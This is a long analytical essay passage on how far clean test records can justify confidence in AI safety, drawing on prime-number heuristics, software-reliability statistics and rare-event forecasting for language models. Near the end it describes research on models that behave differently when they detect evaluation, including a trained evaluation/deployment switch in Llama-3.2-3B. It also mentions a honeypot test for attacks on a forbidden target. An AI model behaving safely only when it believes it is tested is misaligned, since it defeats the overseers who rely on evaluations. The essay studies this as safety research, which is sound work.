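Agreement in the tables cannot exclude an influence that appears only among much larger numbers. The best-understood candidate involved *L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that govern how evenly the primes are spread over different remainders. As Bhowmik and Grimmelt explain, a zero with real part close to 1 would make primes with certain remainders scarcer over some ranges and make the formula inaccurate. The generalized Riemann hypothesis excludes such zeros, and according to IANS (2026), Alpöge's work with Claude in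 November also proved the hypothesis for these L-functions. A result of Hardy and Littlewood that depended on the hypothesis now holds without that assumption. It limits the number of exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture up to any large *X* to at most about √*X*, compared with about *X*^0.72 for the best previous bound. Neither bound rules out every exception, so the conjecture is still open.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Goldbach's conjecture implies this weaker statement, but the proof adds little support for the conjecture. About half of all numbers have an odd number of prime factors, so the statement was likely to be true even if the conjecture were false.

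### Coin tosses and the Mertens conjecture

A similar model, by contrast, suggests that the Mertens conjecture is false. Franklin describes Arnaud Denjoy's idea of going through the numbers not divisible by any square above 1 and writing "heads" for those with an even number of prime factors and "tails" for those with an odd number. *M*(*x*) is then the lead of heads over tails among the numbers up to *x*. About 61% of numbers qualify, so if the results behaved like real coin tosses, the lead would typically be about 0.78√*x*. At any given large *x*, it would have about a 20% chance of exceeding √*x*, the limit that Mertens proposed. Over the long run, it would exceed every fixed multiple of √*x*.

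The coin model therefore implied that the Mertens conjecture was false. It also implied that the Riemann hypothesis was true, because that hypothesis is equivalent to the lead growing more slowly than *x*^(½+ε) for every positive ε. The two claims set almost the same limit on the size of *M*(*x*), and every computation agreed with both, but the model distinguished between them and was right that the Mertens conjecture was false.

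The coin model was wrong about the size of *M*(*x*), though. Real coin tosses would very probably have broken the Mertens bound before *x* reached a million, but no computed value of *M*(*x*) has broken it. Someone could reasonably have taken that as evidence against the model. Edwards, whom Franklin quotes, called Denjoy's idea "quite absurd when considered carefully", but thought it gave the Riemann hypothesis a little plausibility.

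Ingham's result of 1942 was a better reason for doubt, because it concerned the actual *M*(*x*). The ratio *M*(*x*)/√*x* is a sum of waves whose frequencies γ come from the zeros of the zeta function. Ingham proved that if the Mertens conjecture is true, these frequencies must satisfy infinitely many equations of the form

*c*₁γ₁ + *c*₂γ₂ + … + *c*ₙγₙ = 0

where the *c*'s are whole numbers, not all zero. Nobody knew of a single such equation or had any reason to expect one, so Ingham doubted the conjecture. *Linear relations of zeroes of the zeta-function* (2012) recounts this and a later refinement: the conjecture requires infinitely many such equations with every *c* equal to 0, 1 or −1, except that one of them may be 2 or −2. Some limited computer searches for relations among the zeros found none, according to *On the Mertens Conjecture for Elliptic Curves over Finite Fields* (2012).

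After Ingham's 1942 result, anyone who still believed the Mertens conjecture had to accept infinitely many unexplained coincidences. Over the next four decades the verified range grew to 7.8 billion, but this did not explain the coincidences. In 1985 Odlyzko and te Riele refuted the conjecture without assuming anything about the coincidences. Ingham's reasoning also applies to the weaker claim that *M*(*x*)/√*x* stays within some fixed bound, however large. Nobody has refuted this claim, but *A singular series average and the zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2020) calls it probably false for the same reason.

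### Maier's theorem

Cramér's model failed in a less obvious way in the same year. It predicts about (ln *x*)² primes in an interval that starts at a large number *x* and has length (ln *x*)³. At *x* = 10^100, that is about 53,000 primes among 12 million numbers. In the random set, the ratio of the count to the prediction almost certainly approaches 1 as *x* grows.

Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that infinitely many such intervals contain more primes than predicted and infinitely many contain fewer, in both cases by at least some fixed percentage. The same is true for any other power above 1 in place of the cube. The percentages Maier obtained are extremely small, according to *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026), so the deviations had not shown up in tables of primes.

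The cause is again divisibility by small primes. Over a long stretch, removing the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and so on always leaves nearly the same share of numbers. Over a short stretch, the share depends on where the stretch starts, and it can be unusual just after a number that all the small primes divide. Andrew Granville modified Cramér's model to include this effect, which raises the predicted largest gap between consecutive primes up to *x* from about (ln *x*)² to at least about 1.12(ln *x*)². The record ratio of a gap to (ln *x*)² up to 10^18 is 0.92, from a gap of 1,132 that Banks and colleagues list. The data so far fit Cramér's model, although mathematicians have good reason to think it is wrong.

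Cramér's model also seems to overstate how much prime counts vary over longer intervals. In *Primes in short intervals*, Montgomery and Soundararajan give evidence that the true variance is about half what the model predicts for intervals about √*N* long among numbers up to *N*. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) shows that a Cramér-style model also fails for the number of ways to write *N* as a sum of three primes from short intervals.

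None of this undermines the Goldbach calculation much, because it adds up pairs across the whole range from 1 to *n*, where local irregularities should average out. But mathematicians' judgement that Cramér's model can be trusted for such "global" questions and not for local ones is informal, and they reached it partly because Maier had shown where the model fails.

### Euler's several checks

Euler's sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, known as the Basel problem, had support of several kinds. He reached π²/6 by treating the sine function as a polynomial of infinite degree. As a series,

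sin *x* / *x* = 1 − *x*²/6 + *x*⁴/120 − …

and this is zero when *x* is π, 2π, 3π and so on, or minus one of these. A polynomial that equals 1 at *x* = 0 is the product of factors (1 − *x*/*r*), one for each root *r*. Euler assumed that the same holds here, which gives

sin *x* / *x* = (1 − *x*²/π²)(1 − *x*²/4π²)(1 − *x*²/9π²)…

Multiplying out the right side gives an *x*² coefficient of −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². Setting this equal to −1/6 shows that the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6.

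The assumption was risky. Multiplying sin *x* / *x* by e^*x* leaves all the roots where they were, but the new series starts 1 + *x*, so it can't equal the same product. Euler therefore needed other reasons to trust the product for the sine. Agreement to seven decimal places was one, but a numerical match can mislead. Gowers points to the number e^(π√163), which is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

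Someone who calculated twelve decimal places would see only nines and might conclude that it is a whole number.

Better evidence came from the known result that Euler's method reproduced, 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4. Franklin reports that Euler called the agreement "a great confirmation". At *x* = π/2, the product also gives a formula for π that John Wallis had found in the previous century. A mistake in the method could have left any one of these results intact, but it is hard to think of a mistake that would have preserved them all.

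### The presumption of independence

The Goldbach calculation, the coin tosses and Ingham's doubts all depend on treating things as unrelated until someone finds a relation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call this the *presumption of independence*. If we know nothing about how two quantities *X* and *Y* are related, we estimate the average of *XY* by multiplying the average of *X* by the average of *Y*. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, they credit Tao with an earlier statement of the principle and aim to make it as precise as the rules of proof.

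They distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. One is chance, since a random process can produce unusually many or few primes. The other is *defeasibility*, meaning that somebody may notice a connection that changes the estimate completely. For example, Cramér's model predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes *x* and *x* + 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For *twin primes*, *x* and *x* + 2, all the known connections together raise the estimate by only about 30%. The calculated probabilities measure only chance, so a tiny probability of error doesn't make a missed connection any less likely.

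Arguments of this kind are very common. Christiano and colleagues sampled problems from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved ones in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument for more than 75% of the list. Tao, quoted in Schneider (2026), says random models let analytic number theorists confidently predict the answers to many of their open problems. But Christiano and colleagues warn against taking their percentage too seriously, because without exact rules nobody can measure how often an equally convincing argument leads to a false conclusion.

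They propose a *heuristic estimator* to supply exact rules. This is a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. An estimator always gives a number and revises it when given new arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it has a proof. They list six properties a good estimator should have. For instance, its estimates should add up correctly, and repeating an argument should change nothing. They know of no estimator with all six.

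The simplest candidate estimator treats every step of a calculation as independent. In one example, a small logic circuit with three inputs outputs 1 for two of the eight possible inputs, or 25%. The estimator gives 47%, because two intermediate steps share an input and so aren't independent. A more elaborate version uses advice about which connections to track, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. If people may build any true fact about the primes into a random model, they can reach whatever conclusion they like by choosing the facts.

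Even valid arguments can make an estimate worse. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each either 1 or −1, and we don't know which. The best guess for their sum is 0, and a proof that *A* = 1 raises it to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has moved the guess further from the truth. Someone who presents only such arguments can mislead a perfectly rational listener without saying anything false. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Christiano and colleagues also want to use heuristic estimates on neural networks, where they expect formal proof to be impossible.

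### What makes extrapolation reasonable

Goldbach's conjecture and the Mertens conjecture both passed every check by a wide margin. Even numbers had far more pairs of primes than the conjecture requires, and *M*(*x*) stayed about 40% below its bound. Von Sterneck took that kind of margin as evidence for a stricter bound, which turned out to be false. Theory predicts that the margin for Goldbach's conjecture grows with *n*, while Ingham's work gave reason to expect that the margin for *M*(*x*) would eventually disappear. A wide margin in tested cases supports a claim about untested ones only if there is good reason to think that the margin holds or grows in the untested cases.

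That reason must have passed tests it could have failed, on the kind of question at issue. Checking even a few cases exposes an omission like Cramér's neglect of odd and even numbers, because the effect is large at every size. It does not expose an omission like the one Maier found, whose effect is too small to see in any table. Long agreement between a model and the data is therefore much better evidence against large, general errors than against local or late ones.

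A clean record in AI testing is usually just a count of failures. In the honeypot test, OpenAI counted zero attacks by GPT-6 Astra on a forbidden target, but it had no formula for how the chance of an attack changes with the task, the tools or the wording of the instructions. The closest equivalent to the Goldbach tables would be a model of those changes that correctly predicted failure rates in new conditions before anyone measured them.

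## What does a clean record show about the conditions that were sampled?

A clean record is easiest to interpret when real use resembles the tests, with the same kinds of task in the same proportions. We can then calculate an upper limit on the model's failure rate. That limit is low enough for many everyday failures, but far too high for a failure that must not happen even once in a billion uses.

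### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that all the tests are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the limit is

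*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, if a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 failures in 10,000 uses, and a model at that limit would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. OpenAI's monitor raised no severity-4 flags in 54,218 simulated Codex tasks, which gives a limit of about 1 in 18,000. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

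The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. In Mayo's terms, 10,000 clean tests are a severe test of the claim that failures are rarer than 3 in 10,000, but they barely test the claim that failures are rarer than one in a billion. A model that fails once in ten million uses would pass all 10,000 tests 99.9% of the time.

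### Why test suites fall short of random samples

The rule works only if testers draw each test at random from the same pool as real use, the tests are independent, and somebody notices every failure.

Tests are not independent when testers build many cases from a few ideas. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from AI agents in digital workspaces, derives its cases from 76 source tasks. Its designers therefore calculate margins of error by resampling whole tasks, along with every case that belongs to them. If all the cases from a task passed or failed together, a clean record on such a benchmark would be worth only 76 tests, and the limit would be about 4% however many cases there were. (Resampling can't measure the uncertainty in a clean record, because every resample of it is clean too.)

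Repeating the same prompts causes a similar problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models using 9,000 responses from each to the same 90 prompts. If all 9,000 were clean, the average failure rate on those prompts would probably be below 1 in 3,000, but a 91st prompt could still fail most of the time. The paper forecasts incidents by multiplying measured failure rates by the expected number of queries, so the forecasts depend on what counts as a failure. Counting gibberish or a missing refusal as a failure changes even the ratios between models.

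Failures can also come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change. In the paper's model, the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous run failed. A system could fail on 10% of runs overall and still have almost a 90% chance of getting through a long series of tests without a failure, if its failures came in long enough clusters. An AI agent that works for hours in one session might fail like this, since each step builds on earlier ones.

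Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor can't rule out that failures cluster and has too little confidence in the system to begin with, further clean tests eventually lower the confidence that the assessor can justify. This is because a long clean run is what we would expect from a very reliable system, but also from one whose failures come in rare clusters. In some scenarios, the assessor could justify more confidence after a few failures than after none.

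A suite of unusually hard prompts isn't a random sample of real use either, but its difficulty can make a clean record stronger evidence of safety, as with Baker's athletes. The record is weaker evidence if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the suite, because the result then partly reflects the adjustments. Missed failures are simpler to allow for, because if a monitor catches only half of all failures, the limit just doubles to 6/*n*.

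### Will the next billion uses all be clean?

For a grave failure, people may want to know the chance that it never happens. To calculate this, they need a *prior*, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the chance that the next *m* uses are all clean is then

∫(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

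where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For a single further use this is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), Laplace's *rule of succession*. After 10,000 clean tests, the next use has a 99.99% chance of being clean, but the chance that the next billion are all clean is about 1 in 100,000.

The chance that the model passes every further test keeps falling as the number of those tests grows, so with this prior the universal claim that the model never fails has probability zero after any number of clean tests. The philosopher C. D. Broad analysed a finite version with an urn of *n* balls. If the first *m* balls drawn are black, the chance that all *n* are black is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1), which is small unless someone has drawn most of the balls. Zabell (1989) notes that the observation wasn't new, but people saw it as a serious setback for justifying induction with probability.

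It also led Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys to look for a remedy. Scientists are often nearly certain of a general law after seeing a tiny fraction of its cases, and Laplace's prior makes such confidence impossible. As Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* explains, the prior looks neutral, but using it amounts to denying from the outset, without evidence, that any general law is true. Wrinch and Jeffreys instead gave the law its own share of the prior probability. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys suggested setting aside equal shares for "all" and "none".

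Suppose we put half of the prior on a failure rate of exactly zero and spread the other half evenly over all rates. A model with a rate of zero always produces a clean record. If the rate comes from the evenly spread half, a clean record has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1). The probability that the rate is zero is therefore

½ ÷ [½ + ½ × 1/(*n* + 1)] = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After 10,000 clean tests, this is 99.99%. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule of this kind. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) gives his formula for the chance, under this prior, that the next case is clean after *n* clean tests: (*n* + 1)(*n* + 3)/(*n* + 2)².

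Changing the other half of the prior changes the answer again. In the last row of the table, all of that half is on a failure rate of one in a million.

| Prior | Next use is clean | Next billion uses are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 99.99% | 0.001% |
| Half on zero, half spread evenly | 99.999999% | 99.99% |
| Half on zero, half on one in a million | 99.99995% | 50.25% |

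All three rows use the same 10,000 clean tests. The tests can't show which row is right about the next billion uses, because that depends on how the prior divides its weight among very low failure rates, and a clean record is likely under all of them. A model that never fails is certain to pass all 10,000 tests, and one that fails once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing them all. Passing is therefore almost no evidence for one over the other, although the second model would fail about a thousand times in a billion uses.

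The clean record counts against Laplace's prior, which gave it only a 1 in 10,001 chance, but the record rules out only high failure rates. The 99.99% in the table's second row comes from comparing a failure rate of zero with a spread of rates that are nearly all high enough for the tests to have exposed them.

### What safety engineers concluded

Engineers faced the same problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this limit allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

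They calculate that if software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

This is essentially Laplace's result with hours in place of tests. Software that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. Engineers would have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion hours without failure. An engineer who wants an even chance of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe from the start that the software will last a million.

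That belief would need evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual sources of evidence weak. If a development method has succeeded on all of its *n* previous products, the rule of succession puts its chance of succeeding on the next at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12, even assuming the new product resembles the old ones. Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

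Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

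They also examined two possible shortcuts, one of which was to extrapolate from the improvement seen during debugging. In an experimental program, six stages of debugging had cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut was to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the combined system can be far more reliable than any one of them. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others too. Butler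 and Finelli add that confirming independence at the required level would take at least as much testing as the system itself would.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive only one input a month. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. AI developers are closer to this situation than aircraft engineers were, since they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. In their 20-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the outputs is right. Both doubts apply to the Codex test, where one language model simulated the tools and another judged the results.

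The 2011 article also clarifies that Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper set no fixed limit on what testing can establish, though other writers often cited it for one, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. In 1993 they had recommended designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being nearly perfect. British nuclear guidelines did this by ruling out the assumption that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which made separate safety mechanisms necessary.

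### Planning for the worst prior

Since the answer depends so much on the prior, an assessor can start with only the beliefs that the evidence justifies and then use the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. This is *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

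Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply it to software that may contain no faults at all. The assessor gives only the probability *P* that the software is fault-free. They prove that the worst case puts the rest of the prior on a single failure rate *q*. After *n* clean tests, the chance that the next *m* uses are all clean is then

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n*+*m*)] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*]

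and the assessor uses the value of *q* that makes this smallest. A high *q* isn't the worst, because the tests would have exposed it. A *q* of almost zero isn't either, because it would rarely cause a failure later. The worst *q* lies in between, low enough to slip through the tests but high enough to cause trouble in use.

If the coming use is as long as the testing was, the chance of no failure is 83% when *P* is one half and 97% when *P* is 90%. As the period of use gets longer, that chance falls towards *P*, its value without any tests. With *P* at one half, 10,000 clean tests and a billion uses, it is about 50.003%, and the worst *q* is roughly one in 80 million. When the other half of the prior was spread evenly over all rates, the same tests gave 99.99%.

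Strigini and Povyakalo call the even spread of probability over possible failure rates deceptively conservative. It looks pessimistic before testing because it implies that faulty software fails half the time on average. But software that fails so often would probably fail early in testing, so a few clean tests are enough to make faults seem unlikely.

Conservative assessments still require many clean tests even when the assessor specifies more of the prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares the testing needed for 99% confidence that the next 46 uses are clean. With Laplace's prior, the assessor needs 4,602 clean tests. If the assessor instead specifies only how much of that prior falls in each of three ranges, the worst case requires 46,861 in one example. After one failure, the totals rise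 to 9,229 and 52,320. In some cases, no amount of further clean testing is enough after one failure.

The conservative results are much better when use is extended only modestly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which the operator starts with a limited deployment and each period of safe driving supports a somewhat larger or longer one.

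All this assumes a reasonable chance that the software has no relevant faults. That can be a fair assumption for a small program that engineers have checked line by line. It is harder to defend for a language model, which usually picks its words at random according to probabilities it has calculated, and will rarely give a harmful answer a probability of exactly zero. It is usually more useful to ask how small that probability is.

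### Forecasting failures from near misses

A clean record doesn't show whether some prompts came much closer than others to producing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating the probability that a response to each prompt shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

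Their method relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

−ln(−ln *p*)

and assume that the score of the worst prompt among *n* rises in a straight line with ln *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. If the trend continues in a straight line, each further tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent again. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then reach 10^−2, or 1%, and the worst of 100,000 should reach 10%. The test of 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures, but the trend predicts them when many more prompts are used.

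Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one harmful answer or keyword, which they could calculate without sampling responses. They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and forecast how often these would lead it to pick multiple-choice answers such as seeking power.

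The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

| What they forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful instructions: share of requests above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
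| Harmful instructions: chance of at least one such answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of assistants that make one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, though many forecasts did much better. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Many of the large errors involved tiny probabilities, where being wrong by a factor of 1,000 may not matter much. The line also underestimated the worst request only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

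In a more realistic check, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests and looked for harmful keywords. Forecasts for the worst request had an average error of only 0.17 and were right 75% of the time about whether its elicitation probability would exceed one half.

This forecasting method is closer to the Goldbach tables than a count of failures is, because it makes numerical predictions that later measurements can contradict. However, the larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests, while developers would like to forecast billions of queries. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line eventually, but it doesn't specify how many prompts that takes. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real-use prompts come from the same source, and they warn that a forecast can change with the particular prompts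 in the test.

Measuring very small elicitation probabilities by sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some prompts, a harmful response appears only after 10,000 or more samples, and proposes a method that needs fewer. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) adapt techniques that physicists and chemists use to study rare events.

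One such technique breaks a rare event into stages. If one response in 100 passes the first stage, one in 100 of those passes the second, and one in 100 of those passes the third, the final event has a probability of one in a million. Researchers can estimate the probability of each stage from a few thousand samples, instead of generating many millions of complete responses.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a related idea while the model is still writing. They periodically shift their sampling effort to the unfinished responses that look most likely, based on signals inside the model, to end in the rare event, and adjust the weights so that this doesn't inflate the estimate. On safety-related tasks, their method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

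Developers also need to know which estimator to trust. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that a fair comparison has to reflect the harm from errors in both directions, because an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate causes false alarms or misdirects auditors. The paper also finds that a simplifying assumption about the model's internal activity leads mainly to overestimates for rare events.

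Better sampling gives a more accurate estimate for a particular prompt, but the estimate may not hold for a similar one. *Estimating Tail Risks* found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Forecasts across prompts can also miss rare, dangerous kinds of prompt. If one prompt in 50,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none. A forecast based on a line through the ten highest scores would then reflect only the other kinds of prompt, however well the line fitted.

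## Can any number of tests rule out failure in conditions that were not sampled?

Tests alone cannot rule out such failures, because for any finite test record, some possible system would produce exactly that record and still fail in a condition that was not sampled. Tests can still help put an upper bound on the failure rate in new conditions if we also know, for example, how often each condition occurs in testing and in use, or what kinds of system training tends to produce.

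### Goodman's riddle

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle about which general claims past observations support. He invented the word *grue* for anything that is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds not examined before that date.

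"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on the language we start with. He defined "bleen" as blue before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman argued that people are entitled to rely on "green" because, unlike "grue", it has a long history of use in predictions.

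Every test an AI model passes is consistent with two descriptions of it, "safe" and "safe in the conditions tested". The second sounds as contrived as "grue", but it can be true of a model. Emeralds don't react to being examined, whereas a model's output can depend on anything in its input, including details that happen to differ between tests and real use. The fact that "safe" is shorter in English is a weak reason to prefer it, because what matters is which distinctions the network learned to respond to, and English may have no short word for them.

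### The indistinguishability result

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this problem into a theorem. An *evaluation regime* is a finite test procedure, so only finitely many conversations can occur in it. A *hypothesis* θ specifies how a model behaves in every possible conversation. It gives each action *a* a probability

π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*)

where *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is a signal correlated with being in a test, such as the wording of the model's instructions. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a regime if they give the same probability to every set of results that the tests could produce. A hypothesis is *verifiable* only if no other hypothesis is indistinguishable from it.

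The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The tests cover finitely many conversations.
2. The possible hypotheses include some whose behaviour depends on *z*.
3. At least two hypotheses behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere.

So no test in the regime can distinguish those two hypotheses, however many times it is repeated. The probability of a test conversation is the product of the probabilities of the testers' messages and the model's replies, averaged over the signals that occur in tests. Both hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the replies under those signals, so they assign the same probability to every test conversation.

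The result follows almost entirely from the third assumption, that some rival hypothesis matches the tests perfectly, because the tests obviously can't eliminate such a hypothesis. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the result is conditional and holds when nothing else constrains behaviour outside the tests. The paper also grants that tests can find specific failures, measure how well a model copes with known changes, and bound how much it misbehaves in the tested conditions.

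A simulation in the paper has agents cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping in lava. Every test layout has a bridge with visible guardrails around it. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees enough guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 runs in test layouts, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In layouts where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. More runs with full guardrails would never have revealed the difference, but a dozen layouts with fewer guardrails almost certainly would have.

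Santos-Grueiro also trained this kind of switch into a language model, Meta's small open Llama-3.2-3B. The model learned to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. It gave the right label every time on new prompts, but the switch depended on the exact announcements used in training. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in two thirds of the 2,880 it gave no valid label. The reworded deployment announcements produced the deployment label only once. The experiment shows that a language model can be trained to have such a switch, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

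More encouragingly, the paper also shows that a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use only to the extent that its observations differ. The probability of any set of actions can differ between the two settings by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the *mutual information*, a measure of how much the observations reveal about whether the model is in a test.

Suppose an ideal guesser sees everything the model sees, in an equal mix of tests and real uses, and guesses which is which. If the guesser is right only 50.5% of the time, the model's failure rates in the two settings differ by at most one percentage point. That bound would be good enough for many ordinary mistakes. But for a failure that must stay below one in a million, the guesser could be right no more than about 50.00005% of the time.

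### When a limit carries over

Software engineers use an *operational profile*, which lists the conditions a program will meet and how often each occurs. If the tests match the profile, as Salako and Zhao require, the failure rate in testing is a direct estimate of the rate in use. But engineers can rarely know the exact profile before release, as *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) points out, so they need to know how much harm a mismatch can do.

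Suppose that a condition *c* makes up a share *t*(*c*) of the tests and a share *u*(*c*) of real use, and that the model fails in it with probability *f*(*c*). The overall failure rate is the sum of *t*(*c*)*f*(*c*) over all conditions in testing, and the sum of *u*(*c*)*f*(*c*) in use. If no condition is more than *K* times as common in use as in testing, each term in the second sum is at most *K* times the matching term in the first. Therefore

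failure rate in use ≤ *K* × failure rate in testing

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/*n* on its failure rate in testing, at 95% confidence. If the failure rate in use is at most *K* times the rate in testing, the limit in use is 3*K*/*n*. With 10,000 tests and *K* = 2, that is 0.06%.

The limit gets much worse when a condition is very rare in testing. Take one that makes up 1 in 100,000 tests but 1 in 100 real uses, so that *K* is 1,000. The chance that 10,000 random tests all miss it is

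(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

Suppose a condition makes up 1% of real use but only 0.001% of tests, and a model always fails in it and never fails elsewhere. The model has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, yet it will fail in 1% of real use. If testers ignore the mismatch, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, less than a thirtieth of the true rate. Multiplying by 1,000 to account for the mismatch raises the limit to 30%, which is correct but almost useless. Lowering it to 1% would take 300,000 clean tests, and that many tests would miss the condition only about 5% of the time.

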